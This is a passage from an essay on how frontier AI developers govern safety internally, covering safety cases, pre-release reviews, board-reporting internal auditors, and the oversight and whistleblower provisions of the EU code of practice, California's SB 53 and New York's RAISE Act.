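A researcher can ignore advice more easily than a missing approval. In November 2026, OpenAI described a requirement that a model pass a review before it moves from research to use by the company's own staff, and again before release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead.

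With a safety case, the team that wants to train or release a model has to show why it is safe, and can't go ahead until it does. At UCLA, by contrast, the burden was on the safety officer, who had to find a fault and then persuade the professor to fix it. Biosafety committees already put the burden on researchers for riskier experiments, and Eastern's health physicists controlled the licence for radioactive materials.

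These precedents are a fairly direct reason to expect researchers to respond to reviewers who can withhold approval, but they do not show that the work becomes safer. Some of the German officials trimmed projects before their compliance unit saw them, which may or may not have removed any danger. A safety case can also become mere paperwork, like the supplier's bulletin that Patrick Harran submitted as his laboratory's procedure after the UCLA fire.

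The value of a safety case depends largely on who reviews it. A reviewer who can't follow the technical argument may approve anything that looks thorough, and one who reports to the head of the project may not want to refuse approval. Transluce's access to some of OpenAI's safety case documents is therefore useful, even though it will last only six weeks.

A developer could show that its reviews matter by publishing how many ended in a delay, a change or a refusal, and how often leaders overruled the reviewers. If the reviews have never delayed anything, that might be because every team prepared well. This explanation would be more convincing if the models that passed caused fewer incidents than those released before the reviews began.

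Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, proposed a different kind of formal power in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023). Internal auditors would check whether the company's risk management works, rather than approve models, and would report directly to the board, independently of senior management. The board would then have a source of information other than the executives it supervises, and employees would have somewhere to report concerns.

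This would help most when executives are the problem. An auditor who finds that managers cut a week from the safety tests doesn't have to persuade them, because the finding goes to people who can replace them. Texas Tech's safety office had no such way to bypass the department chairs.

Research on banks supports the proposal only in part. Banks with good risk committees tended to lose less in the 2008 crisis, which is evidence for Schuett's emphasis on the board, but a risk committee is not an internal audit team. An AI developer's directors would also need to know enough about AI to recognise when a finding is serious.

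Auditors who report to a board can still miss what happens in the laboratory. Eastern's auditors approved a well-designed system that many professors barely knew. An AI developer's auditors would need to choose their own interviewees and examine a sample of training runs. The most informative figure would be the share of their serious findings that the company corrected by the deadline, reported separately for findings against researchers and against executives.

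### What the laws require

Three sets of rules now reach into the internal organisation of frontier developers. Their status at the beginning of December 2026 is as follows:

| Rules | Status | Internal governance | People who report problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary way of complying with the AI Act; the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these developers since August 2026 | Signatories assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and auditing severe risks | Signatories tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year and do not retaliate |
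| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework and describe how they make sure they follow it | Bans retaliation against certain employees; large developers must provide an anonymous channel |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 | As amended, requires large developers to publish a similar framework | No separate whistleblower protection |

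The European code comes closest to addressing the weak position of oversight staff. Under the code, a company should have a senior manager, such as a chief risk officer, monitor severe risks without also running research or product development. Someone such as a head of internal audit should also give the board or another independent body assurance about the company's methods. This resembles Schuett's proposal, although a company can sign the code and still ignore its risk officer.

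California's law lets developers design their own internal governance but is more specific about reporting. A large developer must send monthly updates to an employee who reports a danger through its anonymous channel, and must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. An ignored finding should therefore reach the board without the employee having to confront a senior researcher. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation of the framework and reporting rules.

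The protection against retaliation covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. This clearly includes a safety researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities. It may include a compliance officer who administers the safety framework, but a contracts lawyer who comes across a problem by accident would have a weaker claim. Other employment laws may protect people outside this definition.

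The California law also lists who may receive a protected report, including the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with authority to investigate. The list doesn't include embedded evaluators from nonprofits such as METR. An employee who took a concern to METR first might therefore have less protection than one who went to the attorney general, even though METR would probably understand the concern better. Lawmakers could close this gap by adding accredited evaluators to the list.

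Deng and colleagues found that pointing to a law seems to help responsible AI staff win support. The evidence on legally required roles is more discouraging, since the banks that Dodd-Frank compelled to add risk officers and committees became no safer. A reluctant AI developer may respond to the European code by just adding a job title, though one that already wants strong oversight may use the code to strengthen it.

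The bank studies also suggest that researchers could find out by comparing developers that had to create these roles with developers that already had them, though there are so few frontier developers that one unusual company could determine the result. The anonymous channels may provide better data sooner. If developers published how many reports they received, what jobs the reporters held and how many reports led to a change, outsiders could see whether a warning from a compliance officer is less likely to lead to a change than a similar one from a research scientist.
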